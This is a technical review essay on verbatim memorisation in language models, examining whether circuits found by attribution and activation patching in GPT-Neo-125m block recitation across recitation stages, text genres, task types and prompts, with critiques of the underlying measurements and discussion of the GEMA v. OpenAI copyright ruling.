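# Whether interventions on model circuits prevent memorisation across different tasks

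## Memorised text, circuits and four meanings of "a different task"

Verbatim memorisation is when a language model, prompted with a stretch of its training text, reproduces exactly or almost exactly the text that follows. A language model is a neural network that learns from a very large collection of documents to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Most of what such a model writes appears in no single document, but models have recited song lyrics, Wikipedia biographies and several hundred digits of pi. Repeated text in the training data causes much of this recitation. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theory on language models, describes experiments in which removing duplicate text from the training data reduced recitation, and others in which models assembled a passage from near-duplicates that only partly overlapped.

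Researchers have also looked for the parts of the models that drive recitation and tried disabling them. This can work very well in the setting where they found the parts. Whether it also works in another setting depends on how the two settings differ.

### Measuring memorisation

Much of the field uses some version of the definition in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022). A passage from the training data is extractable with k tokens of context if the model, given the k tokens that come just before it, reproduces the passage exactly under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. For example, if the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model continues "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable.

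*Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) adds a graded measure called the memorisation score, which is the share of generated tokens that match the true continuation, position by position. If the true continuation has 32 tokens and the model gets 24 right, the score is 0.75. A score of 1 means the sequence is extractable. In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) scored about 16 million Wikipedia excerpts this way on GPT-Neo-125m, a small open model. They used 50 tokens of prompt and 50 of continuation. Only 4,047 excerpts, or roughly one in 4,000, scored 1.

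The choice of k is partly a matter of judgement. A very short prompt leaves many reasonable continuations open, and a very long one can make the test trivial. The score is also sensitive to small differences. One extra comma near the start shifts every later token out of position, so the score drops sharply even though a reader would see the same passage.

Greedy decoding causes a more serious problem. Suppose that at one point in a memorised passage the true next token has a probability of 45% and another token has 50%. Greedy decoding picks the other token, so the sequence counts as not extractable. A chatbot that samples tokens in proportion to their probability would still pick the right one nearly half the time. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) accordingly describes memorisation in terms of unusually high probability, and treats extractable sequences as only some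 of the memorised ones. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) cites evidence that greedy extraction greatly underestimates how much a model has memorised.

An intervention that moves the right token from first place to second at a single point makes a passage no longer extractable by greedy decoding, but the passage may still be easy to sample. Greedy counts remain a common measure of whether an intervention blocks recitation. For example, *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) deletes attention heads to reduce recitation and compares how many sequences the model reproduces greedily before and after the deletion.

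Extractability can also overcount memorised text. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) examined the rare sequences that a 6.9-billion-parameter model appeared to have memorised. About half were filled-in templates, and the prompt usually already contained the parts that vary. Others were counting or repeating patterns, or slight variants of common text. In some cases, a copy of the model saved before it was trained on the sequence could already produce it. To avoid this problem, Huang and colleagues trained pairs of models from the same starting point, inserting chosen passages into the training data of only one. If only the model trained on a passage can reproduce it, that is much stronger evidence of memorisation.

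Knowing a fact is different from memorising a text. A model that completes "Vienna is the capital of" with "Austria" may have been trained on thousands of different sentences containing that fact, and it can often give the same answer when the question is reworded. It need not be able to reproduce any of those sentences. Gan and colleagues treat fact memorisation as a line of research with its own regularities, including that a model's capacity for facts grows linearly with its size. The two kinds of memorisation can overlap, since a phone number is a fact about a person and also a string that is useless unless every digit is right.

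"Memorisation" is also used in work on classifiers, networks that assign each input to a category. If someone labels a photograph of a cat "dog" in the training data, a large enough classifier can learn to answer "dog" for that one photograph. It has then memorised a single exception to a pattern that holds for the other photographs. A passage memorised by a language model is instead a long sequence, and usually an ordinary one. Huang and colleagues also distinguish these two kinds of memorisation, because the texts language models memorise are neither rare nor noisy.

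### A transformer as a graph

Nearly all current language models are transformers. For each input token, a transformer keeps a running state (the residual stream), which is a long list of numbers that starts as a code for the token. Two kinds of component read this state and add to it. An attention head copies information from the states of earlier tokens into the state of the current one. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block does a calculation on one token's state at a time and adds the result to that state. The components are arranged in layers, and each reads the sum of everything that earlier layers have added. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's state into a score for every possible next token.

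Because the running state is a sum, a researcher can split it back into contributions and examine how each one affects each later component. The network can then be treated as a graph whose nodes are the components and whose edges each carry one component's output into a later component's input. Even a small model has many edges. The counts that Lasy and colleagues give for GPT-Neo-125m imply about 32,500.

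A circuit is a small set of edges or components that accounts for most of a model's behaviour on a defined task. The definition of the task matters more than it may seem to. Researchers find a circuit with particular prompts and a particular measure of success, so a "memorisation circuit" is, strictly, a circuit for memorisation as one test set poses it. (Testing every edge separately would take thousands of runs, and researchers usually estimate the importance of all edges at once from gradients.)

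The bluntest way to learn what a component does is ablation, which means replacing its output with zero, or with an average over many inputs, and checking what goes wrong. Later components may never have received a zero there in training, so the model can fail for reasons that have little to do with the ablated component's normal job.

In patching, which is gentler, the researcher runs the model on a second, carefully chosen text, records the outputs of its parts, and pastes some of them into a run on the first text. One of Lasy and colleagues' text pairs describes a Polish weightlifter named Marek. In the clean text, the description ends with a full stop, and the model continues with the memorised next word, "He". The corrupted text replaces the full stop with "who", and the model continues with "competed", which leads away from the memorised entry.

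In noising, the researcher runs the model on the clean text and replaces the values along chosen edges with those from the corrupted text. If "He" is then no longer the top prediction, those edges carried something the recitation needed. In denoising, the researcher runs the model on the corrupted text, which contains "who", and pastes in values from the clean run to test whether they are enough to restore the memorised words. Noising is closer to blocking recitation. Patching an edge changes less than ablating a whole attention head, because only one later component directly receives the altered value.

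Patching needs a matched second text for every prompt, which a researcher can construct but a chatbot answering a stranger does not have. A developer who wanted a permanent block would have to use ablation or change the model's weights (the numbers set by training), and a good result from patching does not show how well either would work.

### Why a block has to hold elsewhere

A researcher tests a block on a limited set of prompts, perhaps a few thousand, but a developer who relies on it needs it to work for whatever any user types. If the memorised text is a password or somebody's address, one prompt that gets past the block is enough to cause harm.

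A copyright case shows why memorisation matters. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case over nine song lyrics brought by GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that GEMA obtained the lyrics from ChatGPT, some exact and some slightly altered, with prompts as simple as asking for the chorus of a named song. According to AFP's *German music body wins copyright case against OpenAI* (2025), the court found that both the memorisation inside the models and the chatbot's outputs infringed copyright. It ordered OpenAI to stop both or face a fine of up to €250,000 in each case. The case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the dispute as pending at the Higher Regional Court.

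The same court has since ruled against the music generator Suno, as Rath (2026) reported in *Klage der Gema* on 31 July. According to Conventus Law, the judges ruled out chance and leading prompts as explanations, then accepted a single output per work as proof. Under that approach, a block that works 95% of the time would give a defendant little protection.

### Four ways for a task to differ

Someone who claims that a block works "on a different task" may mean a different stage of recitation, body of text, type of task or prompt.

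Starting a memorised passage and continuing it are different problems for the network. Before the first memorised token, the prompt may still allow many continuations, but a few words in, the preceding text indicates what follows. Lasy and colleagues built a test set for each stage. The Memorisation Decision task examines the token where the model either enters a memorised continuation or departs from it. The Branch Comparison task compares a model one token into the continuation with one that has already departed from it, as in the weightlifter example. If an intervention only prevents the model from starting a passage, a user who types the first line of a song may still get the second.

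A different task can also mean a different body of text. Lasy and colleagues identified their circuits using Wikipedia text, then tested them on GitHub code, Enron emails and general web pages. All four sources belong to one training collection, the Pile, so the comparison is between genres within it. A narrower question is whether two passages of the same genre depend on the same components.

Changing the type of task goes further, because it also changes what memorisation means. In arithmetic or question answering, there may be no passage to recite. The model may have memorised a single number or the letter of a multiple-choice answer, which it could also have worked out. Extractability is little help here, since a correct answer does not prove that the model memorised it. This matters in practice when benchmark questions leak into training data, a problem that Gan and colleagues discuss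 as contamination, because a high score may then reflect recall of the test.

The last meaning of "a different task" is a different prompt for the same content. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) shows how much the prompt can matter, using OpenAI's early model GPT-2 with the same weights throughout. Under greedy decoding, the model produced the first 25 digits of pi correctly when given "3.14159" and the first 799 when given "pi is 3.14159". Adding the opening digits of e to the prompt raised the count to 824. Laboratory tests of extractability nearly always use the preceding text as the prompt, whereas GEMA asked for songs by name. Showing that a block works when the prompt is the preceding text therefore doesn't show that it works on a request by title.

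Success under one of these changes does not imply success under the others. An intervention on a circuit might work equally well on Wikipedia, code and email because all those tests use the preceding text as the prompt, and then fail when a user asks for the passage in another way. It might also stop recitation in every test because it disables components that the model needs for all text, which would damage many of the model's other abilities too.

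### Suppression and removal

Even a block that held under every one of these changes might leave the passage in the weights. Suppressing an output keeps it from appearing, while removing the information leaves the model as it would have been if it had never been trained on the passage. The paired models of Huang and colleagues give a concrete example of that standard, because one was trained without the inserted text. Disabling an edge while the model runs falls far short of it, because the weights don't change and anyone who restores the edge gets the recitation back.

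How much this matters depends on how the network stores the text, and researchers disagree about that. Lasy and colleagues hypothesise that a compact trigger, which is easy to disrupt, starts retrieval from a store that is spread through much of the model and hard to change. They suggest that safeguards might work better if they targeted the trigger. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) traces memorisation in the Pythia family of open models to influences across the whole network, with peaks in the lower layers and the MLP blocks, which is consistent with a widely spread store. If the hypothesis is right, blocking the trigger suppresses retrieval but leaves the store in place, and a different prompt might reach it by another route.

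Huang and colleagues doubt that models have a dedicated mechanism for memorisation. They argue that a model rebuilds a memorised passage largely with features it uses for ordinary language. The unlearning methods they tested often failed to remove the memorised text and made the model worse.

The distinction between suppressing memorised text and removing it may also come to matter in law. A perfect block on the nine lyrics would satisfy the part of the Munich order that concerns outputs, but not obviously the part that concerns the model. However, the court inferred what the model contained from its outputs, so the block would also take away that evidence. In 2025 an English court reached the opposite view of the image generator Stable Diffusion, holding that the model was not itself an infringing copy. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect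 copyright law to settle on a functional test, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. They find that unsatisfying as policy. Such a test would still make suppression legally valuable even without removal, provided that the block holds for the prompts people actually use.

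## How a memorisation circuit is located

Researchers developed circuit discovery on tasks that come with a ready-made contrast between inputs. For example, to study subject-verb agreement, they compare "The keys on the cabinet" with "The key on the cabinet" and look for the edges that switch the next word from "are" to "is". A memorised passage has no such counterpart, so Lasy and colleagues had to construct one. The conclusions their circuits support about memorisation depend a good deal on how they constructed it.

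### Finding where recitation breaks off

The researchers started with 4,047 Wikipedia excerpts whose continuations GPT-Neo-125m had reproduced exactly. They then removed tokens from the end of each 50-token context until the model no longer reproduced the continuation.

The researchers detected the change using BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures how many short word sequences two texts share. It runs from 0 to 1 and is less sensitive to small differences than the memorisation score. The divergence point is where BLEU dropped sharply, using a threshold of 0.3. For example, one shortened context ends with the statement that Franz Beckert competed in the 1936 Summer Olympics. Wikipedia continues with the heading "References" and the line "Category:1907 births". The model instead wrote that Beckert was born in Berlin, which scored 0.02.

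At the divergence point, the memorised token is no longer the model's top prediction, but the model usually resumes reciting the passage if the prompt includes one more token of it.

Most of the examples Lasy and colleagues print are short athlete biographies, which follow a rigid format. A perfect memorisation score does not exclude filled-in templates like those Huang and colleagues found, so in some of the 4,047 excerpts the model may be completing a familiar format with details from the context.

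### Two sets of text pairs

In the Branch Comparison task, the clean and corrupted texts share the same context, cut at the divergence point. The clean text adds the next token of the memorised passage, and the corrupted text adds the token the model prefers. In one pair, from the entry for Fazalur Rehman, the clean text ends "is a Pakistani field", and the model continues with the memorised word "hockey". The corrupted text ends "is a Pakistani politician", and the model continues with "who".

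The texts in such a pair differ only in their last token. A transformer of this kind computes each token's state only from that token and earlier ones, so the two runs are identical until the last token, and patching can change only how the model processes that token. An advantage is that the passage is held constant, so whatever the model has stored about Rehman is equally available in both runs.

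It also has the drawback that noising can remove the memorised word just by making the model process the last token as "politician" instead of "field". A model can put "hockey" after "Pakistani field" without having memorised a biography. A circuit that only carried the identity of the last word towards the output would do well on this pair.

The Memorisation Decision task constructs its texts differently. The clean text is the shortened context with nothing added, so the model is about to depart from the memorised passage. The corrupted text is a different excerpt that the model has not memorised, but its top prediction there is the token needed to continue the memorised passage. Among the candidates, Lasy and colleagues picked the excerpt closest in meaning to the clean text, as measured by the model's internal representations.

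In one pair, the clean text describes Kim Woon-sung as "a South Korean fencer". The memorised passage continues with a full stop, but the model ranks "who" higher. The corrupted text describes Seong Nak-gun as "a South Korean sprinter", and the model predicts a full stop next.

This dataset probably does not isolate recall. The model isn't recalling the full stop after "sprinter", since Lasy and colleagues chose that text because the model had not memorised it. Patching from the sprinter's text into the fencer's text transfers whatever makes a full stop likely in an ordinary sentence about a sprinter. The problem is clearer in another pair, where the clean text ends "He competed". The model prefers "in" as the next word, and the memorised word is "at". The corrupted text is about a football referee and ends "He officiated", which the model follows with "at". The edges that matter for this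 pair may simply encode that people compete *in* things and officiate *at* them.

The circuit found with these pairs also blocks recitation in the Branch Comparison task, so it evidently contains edges that recitation uses. But those edges could be ones that help choose the next word in any text. It would help to build pairs in the same way from only non-memorised texts and check whether the same edges turn up. Lasy and colleagues don't describe such a control.

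### Which direction of patching blocks recitation

Because the clean text recites in one task and departs from the passage in the other, noising has opposite effects in the two tasks.

| Task | Noising (corrupted values into the clean run) | Denoising (clean values into the corrupted run) |
|---|---|---|
| Branch Comparison | Blocks: a reciting model loses the memorised token | Induces: a model that has departed returns to the passage |
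| Memorisation Decision | Promotes the memorised token where the model was about to depart | Demotes that token in a text the model has not memorised |

Lasy and colleagues at one point describe denoising in the Memorisation Decision task as inducing memorisation, but their summary of the tasks and the way they construct the pairs both imply the opposite.

Only noising in the Branch Comparison task starts with the model reciting memorised text. In the Memorisation Decision task, noising starts from a context where the model is about to diverge from the memorised text, and denoising starts from a text it never memorised. Denoising in this task "removes memorisation" only in the sense that it makes a particular token less likely. So when Lasy and colleagues use the Memorisation Decision circuit to block recitation, they use edges they found by *promoting* memorised tokens. This may work, since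 edges that can switch a choice one way may also switch it back, but it has to be tested.

### Scoring every edge at once

The direct way to find the important edges is to patch each one separately and record the effect, but with about 32,500 edges, 1,000 text pairs would take more than 32 million runs. (There are so many edges because each of the model's 144 attention heads has three separate inputs, and every earlier component feeds each of them.)

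Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from a few runs. It multiplies how far an edge's value would move by how steeply the outcome responds to that value:

$$\text{score}(u,v) = (z'_u - z_u)\cdot \nabla_v L$$

Here component $u$ sends the signal and component $v$ receives it. The output of $u$ is $z_u$ on the clean text and $z'_u$ on the corrupted text. $L$ is the quantity under study, such as the model's score for the memorised token, and $\nabla_v L$ is its gradient with respect to the input of $v$. The result approximates how much $L$ would change from actually patching the edge from $u$ to $v$.

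The estimate is exact if $L$ is linear in the signal being patched, but it can be badly wrong otherwise. Suppose that $L$ rises from 0 to 1 as the signal rises from 0 to 1, and is flat beyond that. The signal is 2 on the clean text and 0 on the corrupted text. Actually patching the edge would lower $L$ from 1 to 0, but attribution patching gives the edge a score of zero because the slope at 2 is zero.

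Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed this by averaging the slope along a path between the two texts. Their method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), is the one that Lasy and colleagues used:

$$\text{score}(u,v) = (z'_u - z_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial L\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z-z')\big)}{\partial z_v}$$

Without a subscript, $z$ and $z'$ are the embeddings (lists of numbers that encode the tokens) of the whole clean and corrupted texts. The expression in brackets is a blend of the two. With $m = 5$, which both groups used, the blends contain 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the clean text. The derivative is the slope of $L$ with respect to the input of $v$, measured on each blend. In the example above, if the signal moves evenly from 0 to 2, the five slopes are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Multiplying their average,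 0.4, by the change of −2 gives an estimate of −0.8. The true effect is −1, and a larger $m$ would bring the estimate closer to it.

Hanna and colleagues compared EAP-IG scores with those from real patching on six simple tasks in GPT-2 small, which has the same arrangement of layers and heads as GPT-Neo-125m. The correlation was above 0.8 on every task, and higher than for plain attribution patching. But EAP-IG scores were not consistently closer to the true values, and they ranked the full list of edges less accurately. EAP-IG did better on the few dozen most important edges, which determine whether a small circuit works. Even so, on a task that requires the model to pick the right name in a sentence, circuits chosen by real patching quickly passed 80% faithfulness, while those from both approximations levelled off at about 60%.

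### From scores to a circuit

Once every edge has a score, the researcher keeps the highest-scoring ones and tests them together with real patching. Faithfulness expresses the result on a common scale:

$$F = \frac{p - b'}{b - b'}$$

Here $p$ is the model's performance with the circuit patched, $b$ its performance on the clean text, and $b'$ its performance on the corrupted text. A score of 0 means the model still behaves as it does on the corrupted text, and 1 means the clean behaviour is fully restored. Noising aims to produce the corrupted behaviour, and the formula gives the noising scores that Lasy and colleagues publish only if $b$ and $b'$ are swapped.

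For example, in the Memorisation Decision task, the memorised token's logit (the raw score that the model turns into a probability) is 1.36 below that of the model's top alternative on the clean texts and 4.32 above it on the corrupted ones. Noising the circuit moved it to about 4.1 above. This shift covers 5.46 of the 5.68 points between the clean and corrupted values, a faithfulness of about 0.96, close to the published 0.95.

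Lasy and colleagues then ran a binary search over the number of edges to find the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 85%. They did this with several choices of metric for ranking the edges and for deciding whether a circuit counts as faithful.

| Task and direction | Edges ranked by effect on | Faithfulness measured on | Edges | Share of all edges | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
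| Memorisation Decision, noising | logit gap | logit gap | 141 | 0.43% | 0.95 |
| | memorised token's logit | logit gap | 332 | 1.02% | 0.89 |
| | logit gap | memorised token's logit | 3,769 | 11.60% | 0.86 |
| | memorised token's logit | memorised token's logit | 1,923 | 5.92% | 0.89 |
| Memorisation Decision, denoising | logit gap | model's preferred token's logit | 5,614 | 17.28% | 0.93 |
| | memorised token's logit | model's preferred token's logit | 1,923 | 5.92% | 0.94 |
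| Branch Comparison, noising | memorised token's logit | memorised token's logit | 78 | 0.24% | 0.96 |
| | memorised token's logit | accuracy | 14 | 0.04% | 0.98 |
| Branch Comparison, denoising | memorised token's logit | memorised token's logit | 141 | 0.43% | 0.95 |
| | memorised token's logit | accuracy | 14 | 0.04% | 1.00 |

Lasy and colleagues regarded circuits with 5% or more of the edges as noisy and did not test them further. This excluded four of the six Memorisation Decision circuits, including both denoising ones. They used the 141-edge circuit from this task in most of their later tests.

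The circuit for deciding to recite is small only when success is measured by the logit gap. With the same ranking of edges, measuring success by the memorised token's own logit raises the edge count from 141 to 3,769. The baselines suggest two reasons. First, between the clean and corrupted texts, the memorised token's logit rises by about 2.1, while the logit of the model's preferred token falls by about 3.6. Most of the change in the gap therefore comes from the preferred token, and a circuit can score well on the gap mainly by lowering that token's logit. Second, the memorised token's logit has a smaller range than the gap, which makes it a stricter test. Missing the target by 0.3 lowers faithfulness by about 5 points on the gap but 14 on the memorised token's logit.

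In the Branch Comparison task, a circuit of 14 edges is enough if the measure is accuracy, the share of prompts on which the memorised token ranks first. Accuracy has the same weakness as greedy decoding, because a prompt counts as blocked even if the memorised token is a close second. The circuit needs 78 edges if the measure is the memorised token's logit, which has to fall nearly as far as it does in the corrupted run.

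These counts are approximate. All seven distinct sizes in the table equal 14 plus a whole multiple of about 63.6, up to rounding, which suggests that the search tried only sizes spaced this way. If so, the smallest circuit it could have returned had 14 edges, and the next smallest had 78. Fewer than 14 edges might have been enough under the accuracy measure, and the number needed under the logit measure could be anything from 15 to 78.

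### How far to trust a 14-edge circuit

This circuit is so small that Lasy and colleagues wondered whether they had found the whole mechanism or only one critical part of it. They compared their circuits with circuits of randomly chosen edges, which had a faithfulness close to zero, so not just any 14 edges would produce the effect.

Because of errors in attribution patching, some of the 14 edges that Lasy and colleagues chose may contribute nothing, and more important ones may be missing. The errors don't undermine the measured effect of noising those edges, because the final test uses real patching. With the 14 edges noised, the memorised token ranked first on about 11% of prompts, against 97% without the patch.

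Attribution patching often makes large errors. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared plain attribution patching with real patching on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the full range of effects, depending on the combination. The errors came mainly from the rest of the network's response to the patch, which calculations confined to the patched component cannot capture. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked seventh by real patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect more than fourfold. An edge misranked this way would be left out of a list of 14.

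In Zhang and Wang's tests, averaging the slope along a path helped much more on some tasks than on others. It cut the error from 18% to 3% on the name-picking task in GPT-2. On completing facts, it cut the error only from 69% to 64% in one model and from 52% to 41% in another. Completing facts is arguably the closest of their tasks to reciting a passage. These results are only a rough guide to EAP-IG, because Zhang and Wang averaged slopes separately for each attention head and did not test memorised text.

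Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the errors of plain attribution patching often don't cancel out over thousands of text pairs. In GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the error, and the method tended to misjudge a given component in the same direction from one prompt to the next. More data would therefore make the estimate more stable but not more accurate. They measured the true effects on a few prompts and used the regularity of the errors to correct the rest, which reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on completing facts.

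Random variation adds to these systematic errors. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, calculated the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small and found that its standard deviation across inputs of the same kind was often about half the mean. With plain attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. They then ran EAP-IG on 100 resampled versions of each dataset and compared pairs of the resulting circuits. Of the edges that appeared in at least one circuit of a pair, an average of 56% appeared in both, across three models and three tasks.

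For two circuits of 14 edges, that would mean sharing about 10. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an overlap of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, which would require 13 of the 14 to match. The four checks that Lasy and colleagues describe do not include rerunning the discovery on resampled data, so nobody can tell from their results whether the circuit would meet that bar. (Different attribution methods can also select largely different edges for one task.)

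*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) traces part of the instability to the EAP-IG formula, which multiplies the average slope by the total change in the signal, as if the signal moved evenly along the path. The paper's alternative weights each slope by how far the signal moved in that step. When the data was resampled, the alternative produced circuits that overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more, with a similar amount of computation.

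A better formula doesn't remove all of the variation, because some of it comes from the model. Wu and colleagues found that sentences testing subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small fell into two groups, based on their templates, whose circuits shared almost no edges. Méloux and colleagues found that rewording prompts had a milder effect, with an average overlap of 0.80. If the memorised excerpts are mostly athletes' biographies, the 14 edges may be specific to that format.

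The faithfulness score can become extremely large when clean and corrupted behaviour are nearly the same, because its denominator is the difference between them. For one sentence, Wu and colleagues found a circuit of 31 edges whose score was off by 0.27 from a perfect 1, and larger circuits that were off by as much as 80. They regard such large errors as mostly harmless results of the division. But they also show that faithfulness on a single input need not rise steadily as edges are added, and a binary search for the smallest faithful circuit relies on a steady rise. Averaging over many pairs should reduce the problem, but *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), which reviews earlier tests of circuits, cites evidence that a good aggregate score can hide poor performance on individual inputs.

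*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) estimates how much a circuit's average score differs between two measurements when only the test prompts change. With 200 prompts, the median difference was 5.6 percentage points. Three of the ten circuits that Lasy and colleagues report exceed the 85% threshold by less than that, all for noising in the Memorisation Decision task. Larger test sets would reduce the noise, but a slightly different sample could still have changed which circuit size passed. The 14-edge circuits scored 0.98 and 1.00, well above the threshold.

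The 14-edge circuit may control how the model uses the last token it has read. The pairs differ only in that token, so a few edges near the input could carry most of the difference. Hanna and colleagues found that one such edge, from the token embeddings to the first MLP block, is essential for subject–verb agreement and often crucial in other tasks. Lasy and colleagues do not list their 14 edges, so this explanation remains a guess. If it is right, noising the circuit would block almost any continuation that depends on the last token, whether or not the continuation was memorised.

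Direct patching could test this, and Lasy and colleagues recommend it as the next step. With 14 edges, it would take only 28 runs per text pair, 14 to patch each edge alone and 14 to patch the circuit with one edge left out. Looking for important edges that the attribution scores missed would take far more runs, but Méloux and colleagues have already measured every edge exactly in a model of the same size.

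## Blocking the start of a recitation, its continuation, and other kinds of text

Lasy and colleagues also applied the Memorisation Decision circuits to the Branch Comparison pairs, and vice versa, then tested the circuits on three kinds of text other than Wikipedia. They concluded that a circuit that can start a recitation can also keep it going, but a circuit for keeping it going cannot start one. They also found that blocking recitation carries over to new kinds of text better than inducing it does.

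The tables in their appendix partly bear out the difference between starting and continuing. They give much less support to the difference between blocking and inducing. (The prose beside the tables sometimes attaches a figure to the wrong token, so the tables are the better guide.)

### Using the circuit for starting to block continuation

In the Branch Comparison results, the memorised token is the next token in the passage ("hockey" in the entry on Fazalur Rehman), and the alternative token is the one the model predicts on the other branch ("who" in the same entry).

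Without a patch, GPT-Neo-125m ranked the memorised token first on 97.35% of the clean texts. When Lasy and colleagues noised the 141 edges of the Memorisation Decision circuit, the figure fell to 12.93%. Noising every edge, which is the same as running the model on the corrupted text, lowered it to 13.26%. The circuit's drop of 84.42 points is slightly larger than the full model's 84.09, which gives the published faithfulness of 1.00. A circuit of 332 edges gave the same result.

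Intervening on the edges therefore blocks recitation, even though Lasy and colleagues found them by promoting memorised tokens. Denoising the same edges also induces memorised tokens on these pairs. With 141 edges denoised, the memorised token ranked first on 68.87% of corrupted texts, up from 13.26%, and with 332 denoised it ranked first on 88.00%.

Most of the 13% that remains after blocking is probably not recitation. On the clean texts, the memorised token ranks first in 97.35% of cases and the alternative token in 12.69%. These add up to 110.04%, and two different tokens can't both rank first, so the two must be the same token in at least 10% of the pairs. In those pairs, a model that had completely stopped reciting the passage would still produce the memorised token.

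However, a score of 1.00 is easier to reach here than in the Memorisation Decision task, because the measure is accuracy. The comparison with random circuits is also a weak test, since most edges probably contribute little to any single prediction. The 141 most important edges for an unrelated task, such as subject–verb agreement, would be a better comparison.

### Using circuits for continuing at the start

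For the reverse test, Lasy and colleagues applied three Branch Comparison circuits to the Memorisation Decision pairs. The logit gap is the memorised token's logit minus that of the model's preferred token, and noising should raise it from −1.36 to 4.32. Denoising, which is the blocking direction in this task, should raise the preferred token's logit from 9.4 to 13.02.

| Run | Logit gap | Preferred token's logit | Preferred token's log-probability | Memorised token's log-probability | Published faithfulness |
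|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text, no patch | −1.36 | 13.02 | −5.55 | −6.91 | |
| Corrupted text, no patch | 4.32 | 9.4 | −9.39 | −5.07 | |
| Noising, 14 edges | 0.98 | 7.70 | −21.82 | −20.84 | 0.41 |
| Noising, 78 edges | 2.02 | 8.28 | −12.60 | −10.58 | 0.59 |
| Noising, 141 edges | 2.77 | 9.01 | −11.42 | −8.65 | 0.73 |
| Denoising, 14 edges | −0.11 | 8.06 | −20.90 | −21.01 | 0.38 |
| Denoising, 78 edges | −1.38 | 10.79 | −10.99 | −12.37 | 0.38 |
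| Denoising, 141 edges | −1.10 | 11.35 | −9.42 | −10.52 | 0.53 |

(The 141-edge circuit in this table comes from the Branch Comparison task. It only happens to match the Memorisation Decision circuit in size. The memorised token's log-probabilities are not in the published table but follow from it, because two tokens' log-probabilities differ by exactly as much as their logits.)

Noising 14 edges moved the gap from −1.36 to 0.98. That is 2.34 of the 5.68 points between the clean and corrupted values, which gives a faithfulness score of 0.41.

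The same check fails for 14 edges in denoising. The preferred token's logit should have risen from 9.4, but it fell to 8.06. The score should therefore be (8.06 − 9.4) / (13.02 − 9.4), or about −0.37, but the published table has 0.38. The table probably lost a minus sign. The corrupted run's other figures imply that its unrounded value was closer to 9.42 than 9.4, which would give a score of −0.38. So the smallest circuit moved the logit in the wrong direction, and the best score in the blocking direction was 0.53.

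A logit means little by itself, since adding the same amount to every token's logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The log-probabilities are more informative. Noising was supposed to make the memorised token more likely, and with all three circuits it became less likely. The gap still rose, but only because the preferred token lost even more. With 14 edges, both tokens ended up with an average probability of around one in a billion, if these are natural logarithms, so the model must have favoured some other token entirely. (An average of −5.55 is already oddly low for a token that ranks first, so only the comparisons between rows are safe to use.)

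Denoising produced a similar pattern. The preferred token didn't become more likely with any of the three circuits, but the memorised token became much less likely with all of them, falling from −5.07 to −10.52 or lower. If Lasy and colleagues had scored denoising by the logit gap, as they did noising, the circuits would have received 0.78, 1.00 and 0.95.

So the continuation circuits are poor at making the model produce a particular token at this point, whether the memorised one or the preferred one. The starting circuits were much better at this on the Branch Comparison pairs, so the asymmetry is real to that extent. But it doesn't follow that continuation circuits are poor at displacing the memorised token.

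Nobody has found a compact circuit that blocks the start of a recitation and restores ordinary text. Only two circuits passed the 85% threshold in denoising, and Lasy and colleagues set both aside as too noisy. When they used their 141-edge Memorisation Decision circuit for denoising, the preferred token's logit fell from 9.4 to 7.6, a faithfulness of about −0.50.

### Whether a recitation has a single start

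The Memorisation Decision and Branch Comparison tasks examine neighbouring positions in the same passage, because a clean Branch Comparison text is a clean Memorisation Decision text plus one token. How the circuits behave 20 or 30 tokens into a recitation is unknown.

Lasy and colleagues also scored only the next token, so they didn't test whether the patched model would return to the passage a few words later. This may not matter much for exact recitation, because small errors accumulate. If a model gets each token right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it completes 50 tokens in a row only about 8% of the time. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* shows that a moderate loss of confidence can greatly reduce exact recitation. In Pythia-2.8B, removing 396 of 1,024 attention heads reduced the top token's average lead on memorised text from 8.8 logits to 3.6. The lead was still larger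 than on ordinary text, but the number of 32-token passages the model recited exactly fell from 20,000 to 2,875.

Next-token results can also mislead in the other direction. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Hakimi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) gave OLMo-7B the true text up to each token, checked its next prediction, and found 6,831 candidate memorised sentences. The model reproduced only 634 of them when it had to write 20 tokens on its own. Part of the drop comes from the second test's stricter threshold (a BLEU of 0.75 instead of 0.5), but a model can clearly predict much of a passage token by token without being able to recite it.

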